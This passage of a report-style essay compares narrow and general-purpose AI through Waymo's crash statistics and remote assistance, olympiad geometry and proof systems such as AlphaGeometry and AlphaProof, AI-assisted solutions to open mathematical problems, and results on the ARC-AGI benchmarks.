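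Waymo's cars were especially good at avoiding collisions with the car in front. They had two, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other cars rear-ended them 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, but that difference could be chance. There were three crashes with cyclists, about as many as one would expect from human drivers, but that is too few to draw a conclusion.

Several things limit what one can infer from the study:

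- Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. The researchers tried to be careful by counting every "maybe" against Waymo.
- Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo may have driven more on slow streets, but there are no mileage figures by speed limit to check this.
- About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. That makes injuries less likely, so it flatters Waymo's rate of injury crashes, which was 81% lower than the human rate.
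- The human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones. The study compares Waymo with how people actually drive, and a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to meet.

The results also apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data. Cruise, a competitor, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard, but without that data nobody can calculate its crash rate. In 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the company's driverless programme later closed. As with medical software, the success of one narrow system doesn't guarantee that another will work.

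The yearly figures are partial evidence about Gemini's role. Google released Gemini in December 2023, so it probably had little effect on how the cars drove before 2024. From 2021 to 2023, the cars covered 9.97 million driverless miles and had 17 crashes that met the study's standard. At the human rate for those years, there would have been about 41, so the cars already had 58% fewer crashes than people, very likely without any help from Gemini.

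### Waymo's own figures and the question of deaths

Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Compared with average drivers over the same distance, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. In Austin, where Waymo's mileage has grown from half a million to 21 million, injury crashes were 84% below the human rate.

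These percentages depend heavily on the estimate of the human rate. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers used 1.27. Waymo's figure covers only the county where its cars drive, gives extra weight to the districts they use most, and includes an estimate of unreported crashes. These adjustments are reasonable, but together they make the cars look much better. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than the IIHS rate of 1.49 for all four cities, even though Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that people might never report to the police.

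Some critics distrust the figures because of their source. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* notes that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research that the company cites. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* grants that outside analyses would be more credible, but replies that the data are public and anyone can analyze them. The IIHS researchers did their own analysis, but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

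In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman says that nobody has enough data to know anything about deaths yet, and that Waymo will have to drive a billion miles first. Koopman is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied the safety of self-driving cars.

According to IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in only two, we couldn't rule out luck, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. Over a billion miles, we would expect about 22 fatal crashes at the human rate, so a real difference would be much easier to see.

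Koopman is right that Waymo hasn't driven enough to compare deaths separately, and Waymo agrees. But this isn't a reason to doubt the figures on injuries, which come from far more crashes. Koopman also points out that most of the data come from places with fairly good driving conditions. Waymo's comparison includes almost no driving in snow, and the company temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road.

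### People who help from a distance

Waymo's cars can ask people for help. They would be a much weaker example of what narrow AI can do if they needed people to do the hard parts. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

When the software has low confidence about something, it sends a question, and the next available agent answers within seconds. Agents can also suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the suggestion, for example because a cyclist is about to enter the path. The agents don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. Waymo has a tool that would let specially trained agents move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had used this only in training.

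Some of the agents' work, such as checking whether a car is clean, is part of a taxi driver's job but not part of driving. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week, so even with no idle time, the agents could spend an average of less than two minutes on each. They clearly aren't driving the cars, but a few seconds of advice may be crucial in a situation the software can't handle. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the same kind of help for driverless trucks and gives an unusual road closure as an example of when human judgement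 is useful.

It would therefore be useful to know how often the cars request help from remote agents and how often the response changes what the cars do. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for both figures in February 2026. All seven refused to say how often their agents step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo replied that the number of requests isn't a good measure, because its software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent responds. That may well be true, but it doesn't justify withholding how often an agent's advice changed the car's plan.

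All the companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, Markey doubts this because of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car had correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. School Bus Fleet reports that several other vehicles then passed the bus illegally, and the car sent an agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no. The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. There was no crash.

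Markey's report also criticises Waymo for employing half its agents in the Philippines, where they don't need a US driving licence. But this agent worked in Michigan, so distance and foreign traffic rules are unlikely explanations.

The companies' assurance seems more believable for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, which gives the software a good reason to reject the path. But when the software is uncertain whether a bus has its signals on, it has little to check an agent's answer against. In this case the car would have done better without help, as would the doctors who followed faulty advice from an AI.

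### School buses and construction zones

The mistake in Austin was one of many. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars had failed to do so since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

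Waymo had found a fault in its software that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then continue. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now handled school buses better than people do. Waymo then issued a formal recall, but refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend its service. The incident on 12 January happened after the update, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

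Waymo's claim to be better than people could still be true. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, so human drivers evidently make this mistake too. Comparing the two groups would require knowing how many buses each stopped for. But Waymo's mistake seems harder to correct than a person's. A learner driver can understand the rule from one sentence and apply it to the next bus she sees. Waymo had to change its software and send it to the whole fleet, and some cars still made the mistake. The Go program KataGo had a similar weakness, and kept losing to variations of the same trap even after retraining.

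Construction zones on freeways have caused even more trouble. Waymo only began offering freeway rides around San Francisco in November 2025. A year later, California banned its driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (Сега, 2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article, reports that three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. A video from the next day shows a Waymo car trying to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The state said that the cars had repeatedly driven into zones with workers and machinery, and that there had been similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in every city where it had offered them.

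We can learn almost nothing about such failures from crash statistics. Driving past a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, and neither the IIHS study nor Waymo's own comparison includes freeways. Both mostly measure how well the cars handle ordinary situations, which make up nearly all driving. So Waymo's cars may have far fewer crashes than people do on city streets, and California may still have had good reason to keep them off its freeways.

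Whether a situation is rare also depends on who is driving. Suppose a situation comes up once in a million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years, and would have to rely on common sense. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in early 2026, so it would meet the same situation about four times a week. That gives the company examples to learn from, which no single driver gets. But the cars run the same software, so they are likely to make the same mistake until somebody fixes it, as the three cars in the construction zone may have done.

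The remaining difficult situations, such as school buses and roadworks, may not require general intelligence, because more examples or better software may be enough to deal with them. Waymo's methods seem to partly support the opposite view, since it uses a model trained with Gemini for unusual scenes and asks people when the software is unsure. A situation that the cars' makers had not anticipated would be a stronger case for general intelligence, because a person's common sense is still very useful there. While its freeway service is suspended, Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained people behind the wheel.

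## Olympiad geometry and mathematical proof

The statement of a geometry problem contains everything the solver needs, and the rules of proof don't change. The solver never faces the surprises a driver does, such as a flooded road or a school bus with unclear signals. People still thought that hard geometry problems required insight, because a proof often depends on a point or line that isn't in the problem statement.

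Many of the hardest such problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points. The problems cover geometry, algebra, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). About 8% of contestants win gold medals.

A much easier problem shows why an added point can matter. A triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding the point D halfway between B and C and drawing a line from A to D splits the triangle into two, ABD and ACD. These have three matching sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC, and they share AD. They therefore have the same angles, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

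Once point D is added, the rest of the proof is routine. The hard part is thinking of D, because one could add infinitely many other points and most would be useless. *AI for Mathematics*, a 2026 survey, explains that a program that only draws conclusions from given facts can't introduce new objects, which complex proofs often need.

### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, described a DeepMind program called AlphaGeometry that divides the work between two parts. A symbolic engine does the routine reasoning, and a small language model proposes new points. It solves the triangle problem like this:

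1. A person writes the problem in a special geometry language.
2. The engine applies its rules to the given facts, then to the results, until it can derive nothing new. It doesn't reach the goal.
3. The language model proposes a construction: D, the midpoint of BC.
4. The engine starts again with D in the diagram, and this time it proves that the angles are equal.

If the engine had failed again, the model would have proposed another point, and so on. On olympiad problems, the program tries many proposals at once. Its solution to one 2015 problem needed three added points.

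The engine combines if-then rules about geometry with simple algebra. It writes facts about angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and works out what else must be true. For instance, if a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then b = d, because both are the average of a and c.

The language model learned to propose points without seeing any human proofs. The researchers generated random diagrams, ran the engine on them, and traced which points it had used to prove each new fact. Suppose a diagram contains a triangle ABC and a point H, with BH perpendicular to AC and CH perpendicular to AB. The engine uses two other points in the diagram, D and E, to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC. Stating this theorem doesn't require D and E, so the researchers moved them from the problem into the proof. The model could then learn from the example how to add useful points.

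This process produced 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which had added points. The model had only 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 symbols, so it couldn't have discussed geometry or any other subject in English.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2022. Its deduction engine alone solved 14, and the best earlier program solved ten. An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 and an average silver medallist 22.9. OpenAI's GPT-4, a far broader model, solved none when it had to write whole proofs. When GPT-4 proposed points for the engine, they solved 15 together, one more than the engine alone.

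The comparison with people is rough. A contestant's four points out of seven count as 0.57 of a solved problem, while the program got either one or zero. The program also had thousands of processors, and people had already translated the problems for it. About a quarter of the olympiad's geometry problems couldn't be translated into its language, even without counting those that involve combinatorics. But the proofs were readable, and a coach of the US olympiad team recommended full marks for the solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems.

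Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, reported that the next version, AlphaGeometry 2, solved all 30. It also solved 42 of the 50 problems in a set covering every olympiad geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, compared with 40.9 for an average gold medallist. OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini solved none of the 50. AlphaGeometry 2 had a faster engine, a richer geometry language and new language models that used Gemini's architecture. Some were trained only on geometry, while others started from versions of Gemini specialised in mathematics. AlphaGeometry 2 still couldn't handle inequalities, solid geometry or problems with a variable number of points.

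### Simpler methods

One can also solve many of these problems without adding points. In the 1970s the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün developed a method that turns geometry into algebra. In the triangle problem, B can be at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y).

- AB = AC means that x² + y² = (x − 2)² + y², which simplifies to 4 − 4x = 0.
- The angles at B and C are equal if the sides rise equally steeply from both ends, so y/x = y/(2 − x). This rearranges to 2y − 2xy = 0.
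- But 2y − 2xy is just y/2 times 4 − 4x. So whenever the first equation holds, the second does too.

This proves the theorem without the midpoint or any other new idea. On harder problems the equations become enormous, and a human reader learns very little from the proof.

AlphaGeometry's creators had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues retested the method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) and solved 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds each. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of those 15. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, without its language model, together solved 21. Wu's method resembles human reasoning much less than AlphaGeometry does, but it also works for solid geometry, and Sinha and colleagues write that similarity to human reasoning and generality are distinct.

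Even the added points may not require much insight. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe HAGeo, a solver they built with no neural network. It solved 25 of the 30 problems when it added points at random, and 28 when it followed simple rules for choosing them. For example, it favored points where three lines in the diagram happen to meet, and midpoints that happen to lie on a circle. The researchers also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which reduces AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

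| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Wu's method, as rerun in 2024 | 15 |
| Average contestant | 15.2 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 (24 after the correction) |
| HAGeo with random points | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
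| HAGeo with its preferences | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 |

HAGeo can make many bad guesses and still solve a problem, because its engine is about 20 times faster than the original AlphaGeometry's and it can make up to 4,096 attempts at each problem. A person can try only a few points, so they have to choose them well. People may therefore need insight because they are slow, not because the problems require it.

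That explanation works less well for the hardest problems. Duan and colleagues collected 409 more problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty. HAGeo solved 70% of them but only two of the 22 hardest, even with 8,192 attempts at each. The original AlphaGeometry, running on similar hardware with a smaller search than in its published test, solved 43% of the problems and none of the 22 hardest. Better guesses may well matter more as the problems get harder.

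### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

DeepMind built AlphaProof for the olympiad subjects other than geometry. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A proof in Lean consists of commands called tactics, which change what remains to be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that for every whole number n there is a larger prime. One tactic introduces a number p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. If p were n or less, it would divide n!, so dividing n! + 1 by p would leave a remainder of 1 and p couldn't be a factor. Therefore p is larger than n. The number n! + 1 doesn't appear in the original statement, just as D doesn't appear in the triangle problem.

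AlphaProof searches for proof steps, called tactics, much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves, but its network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the program has to prove all of them.

AlphaProof's network first learned from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs, then mostly from its own attempts. There weren't nearly enough problems in Lean, so a model based on Gemini translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a translation that changed a problem's meaning was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. For an especially hard problem, it can generate simpler or more general variants and train on those before it tries again.

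At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point below the gold medal threshold.

The programs had advantages that contestants don't get. Experts translated the problems into formal languages, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each problem it solved. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly ruled out most of the wrong ones. The programs solved neither combinatorics problem. On past olympiad problems, AlphaProof later solved only 20% of those in combinatorics, compared with over 70% in algebra and number theory.

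### General-purpose models at the olympiad

A year later, general-purpose models did better under much more realistic conditions. A version of Gemini scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators marked them. An experimental OpenAI model also got full marks on five of the six problems, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

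However, Google had prepared Gemini specially for the contest, with extra training in multi-step reasoning and proof, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints about olympiad problems. The result shows that a model built for many kinds of task could outdo DeepMind's specialised provers with some further training and without Lean, but not how well an ordinary chatbot of the time would have done.

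In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on the olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) adds that Deedy Das, an investor, tried the same problems on four other systems and reported a perfect 42 points for each. Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, which make general-purpose models, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, which specialises in mathematics. The olympiad had become too easy to separate the best specialists from the best general-purpose models.

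### Open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented student can find in a few hours. An open problem may be too hard for anyone to solve yet, but some are open mainly because few people have tried them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", in some cases only because someone had found an old solution (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

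The first open problems that AI solved were fairly modest. In late 2025 GPT-5 solved one for the mathematician Johannes Schmitt, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that the open problems solved so far were about as hard as an easy or medium olympiad problem.

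The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) says this assessment was obsolete by May. That month an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post that it was a general model and that nobody had fine-tuned it for mathematics.

Much bigger results followed in August, when OpenAI's model Astra solved ten well-known open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi reported that two general-purpose models already available to the public, Sol and Fable, then solved one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations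 of fluid flow, in September and released 706 results at once in October.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose which approaches to explore while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that he used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't easily tell how much extra mathematical training it had.

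In these results, specialised software checked proofs rather than finding them. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by hand, and specialists confirmed it within a day using several independent proof checkers. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* describes an earlier case in which ChatGPT found a proof in 15 minutes and a user formalised it with a specialised tool called Harmonic. As in AlphaGeometry, a model proposes ideas and a program applies strict rules, but the model now draws on far more knowledge.

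### Why breadth helped

General-purpose models have overtaken specialists in mathematics, as they have in translation. One reason is that a narrow prover needs a lot of work for each new branch of mathematics. Trinh and colleagues wrote that applying AlphaGeometry's method to another branch would require a formal language for that branch, a way to generate random problems, an engine to reason about them, and a way to trace what each proof used. A language model can learn from textbooks and papers in every branch, and it can read problems as people write them.

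Breadth also helps when a proof combines ideas from different places, as GPT-5's did. A month before the full Riemann proof, OpenAI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026) that this earlier proof used many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. A system that knows only one branch of mathematics would have fewer such ideas to combine.

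But a model can have broad mathematical ability and still lack general intelligence. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis but have little ability beyond mathematics and coding, and so struggle to plan a wedding. Axiom Math's perfect olympiad score suggests that a system built for mathematics can solve problems well beyond geometry. No specialised prover has matched the Riemann result, but that alone doesn't show that the task requires a general-purpose model.

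For geometry, a specialist system may still be cheaper to run than a general-purpose model. HAGeo solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 olympiads in under 20 seconds each, on a machine without the graphics chips that language models normally need. Someone first has to translate the problem into the solver's language, which *NL2AGBench* (2026) calls a key bottleneck. General-purpose models can do much of this translation. In Chervonyi and colleagues' tests, Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that AlphaGeometry 2's language could express.

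## Puzzles designed to test general intelligence

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a score on a single task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because its developers can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. AlphaGeometry, a later system, trained on 100 million theorems before it attempted any olympiad problems. A student who read one theorem a minute without sleeping would need 190 years to read them all.

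Chollet also explained why people infer intelligence from skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would also have let them learn many other things. A person's skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence. Deep Blue got its skill from its builders, so its victory is evidence of *their* intelligence. Chollet concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is the task of learning a broad range of new skills.

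He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His definition accounts for the range of tasks the system can learn, how much they differ from what it has met before, how much it knew at the start, and how much practice it needed. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at the same new games, the one that needed 100 practice games is more intelligent than the one that needed a million. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about this definition, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

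Chollet did not object to measuring skill when skill is all that anyone wants. For example, a hospital that buys software to read mammograms doesn't need to care how many mammograms the software trained on.

### How the puzzles work

Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test learning rather than skill. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

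A very easy puzzle of this kind might look like this, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
R . .     . . .      . B .     . . .      . R .     ? ? ?
. . .  →  . . .      . . R  →  . . .      . . .  →  ? ? ?
. B .     R B .      . . .     . B R      . B .     ? ? ?
```

In both examples, the coloured cells fall to the bottom. In the test grid, the red cell has a blue one below it, which neither example shows. Someone who thinks of the cells as solid objects will expect the red one to land on the blue one, so they will put it in the middle row. A program that had only learned to move every coloured cell to the bottom row would get this wrong.

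According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles require only "Core Knowledge", such as what an object is and how to count. Children usually have this by the age of four. The puzzles don't require language or facts about the world, and each has its own rule. Official scores come from puzzles that aren't public, so in theory nobody can prepare for them.

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in 2025, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained members of the public had solved, out of the two to ten people who tried each one. So some people can solve each puzzle, but a typical person might not solve all of them.

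### The Tiny Recursive Model

The ARC Prize Foundation has run contests on these puzzles since 2024. During the first one, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024).

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters, and reported that it solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In October, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported a better result from the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler network with 7 million parameters. DeepSeek's language model R1 has almost 100,000 times as many parameters as TRM.

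TRM works with three things: the question, its current answer, and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It solves a puzzle like this:

1. It starts with a standard first answer and standard notes.
2. It updates the notes six times, each time using the question, the current answer and the previous notes.
3. It uses the notes to revise the answer.
4. It does steps 2 and 3 twice more, which completes one round. It can do up to 16 rounds.

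The same two-layer network makes every update, so it may run 16 × 3 × 7 = 336 times on one puzzle. In training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after each round, and the network learns to improve whatever answer it has so far. If an early answer put the red cell in the bottom row, a later round could move it up. A language model normally writes its answer from beginning to end, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

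TRM solved 44.6% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37% and 4.9%, and R1 scored 15.8% and 1.3%. A small narrow system thus beat some leading general-purpose models of the time on a test of general intelligence, though xAI's Grok 4 scored higher, with 66.7% and 16%.

TRM is very narrow. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained versions of it on extremely hard Sudokus and on large mazes, on both of which the language models in the comparison scored zero. The design that was best at Sudokus solved 87% of them after training on only 1,000, but it solved none of the mazes. Another design solved 85% of the mazes and 75% of the Sudokus, after separate training for each.

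### Where the small networks' scores come from

HRM's result attracted a lot of attention, so the foundation tested it. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that it solved 32% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. The testers then changed one part of the system at a time:

- HRM's creators had emphasised its brain-inspired design, which combines a slow planner with a fast worker. An ordinary network of the same size came within about five percentage points.
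- Revising the answer mattered much more. Allowing a single revision raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight rounds instead of one doubled it.
- HRM had trained on the worked examples of 960 puzzles, including the 400 on which its creators then tested it. When the testers left out the other 560, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% before.

HRM's training included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to the test grids, and ARC Prize wrote that this did not amount to leaked data. People also study a puzzle's examples before they answer.

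A more serious problem is that HRM isn't given a puzzle's examples when it answers. It gets only the test grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, so it relies on training to have linked that code to the right rule. If someone gave it a new puzzle, or the falling-cells puzzle under a new code, it couldn't use the examples until someone had trained it on them. TRM has the same limitation.

Both networks also depend on data augmentation, the practice of making extra training puzzles by altering existing ones. Their creators made about 1,000 versions of each puzzle by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. If we turn the falling-cells puzzle on its side, the cells move sideways instead of down, but the examples still share one rule. The network answers every version, and the program then reverses the alterations and picks the most common answer. HRM did nearly as well with 300 versions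 as with 1,000.

Augmentation gives the network the knowledge that a puzzle still makes sense after rotation, which one could argue it should have to find for itself. Chollet's definition counts this as knowledge the system had at the start. But people also know what a rotated shape looks like, so I wouldn't call it an unfair advantage over them.

A network called CompressARC avoids most of these objections. Chollet and colleagues describe how its creators, Liao and Gu, train a new network from scratch on each puzzle alone, so it clearly doesn't solve puzzles by remembering others. Training searches for the shortest description of the grids. "Coloured cells fall" is much shorter than a list of where every cell ends up, and it also determines the missing grid. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle, yet it solves 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 set.

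### Contest winners, general-purpose models and cost

The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24%, ahead of teams with 16.5% and 12.6%. NVARC had trained its system on large numbers of artificial puzzles. The system then trained further on each new puzzle's examples before answering, without a person having to arrange it.

General-purpose models scored higher but cost more. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the puzzles. The company Poetiq raised this to 54% with software that made the model check and revise its solutions, at about 38 times the cost.

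At the other extreme, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. For the falling-cells puzzle, a suitable program might find every coloured cell and move it down until something blocks it.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
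|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2% | $1.68 |
| AlexNot | 13.3% (public puzzles) | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because Chollet's definition of intelligence is about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of methods, found systems with similar scores whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. But cost measures efficiency only roughly. For example, HRM's price includes its training, while a language model's price per puzzle doesn't reflect how much text it was trained on.

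Small networks improved quickly in 2026. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a network that matched TRM's score after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. The whole run cost 67 cents. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Unlike HRM, it receives a worked example along with the test grid.

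The best contest entries then caught up with the leading general-purpose models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for the grand prize. The winning system, from the Austrian group Fields Model, scored 91.25%. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% in July. The contest usually allows $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

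The winner may not count as narrow AI. The team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, states that the system used open-source AI and ran without internet access. If that included an open language model, the system probably applied broad knowledge to one kind of puzzle, much as the specialist translation models apply theirs to translation. The best network trained from scratch that Faisal mentions had 76 million parameters and scored 35.69%. Narrow systems without broad training can therefore solve many of these puzzles, but not yet at human level on the harder set.

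### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation replaced static puzzles with simple video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that come without instructions, so the player must work out what the actions do and what the goal is. A network that has learned to fill in a missing grid is of little use in these games. People solved every game, while the leading models scored below 1%.

The comparison with people was harsher than it sounds. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on the number of actions a player needs. For each level a player completes, the formula is:

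score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the second-best of ten first-time human players finished a level in 20 actions and the AI finished it in 40, the AI scores 25%. Most people would also score below 100% against that player. Only actions in the game count, so time spent thinking doesn't lower the score.

Models soon did much better. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The complete test cost about $26,000 in the standard set-up and about $19,000 when the model kept its reasoning.

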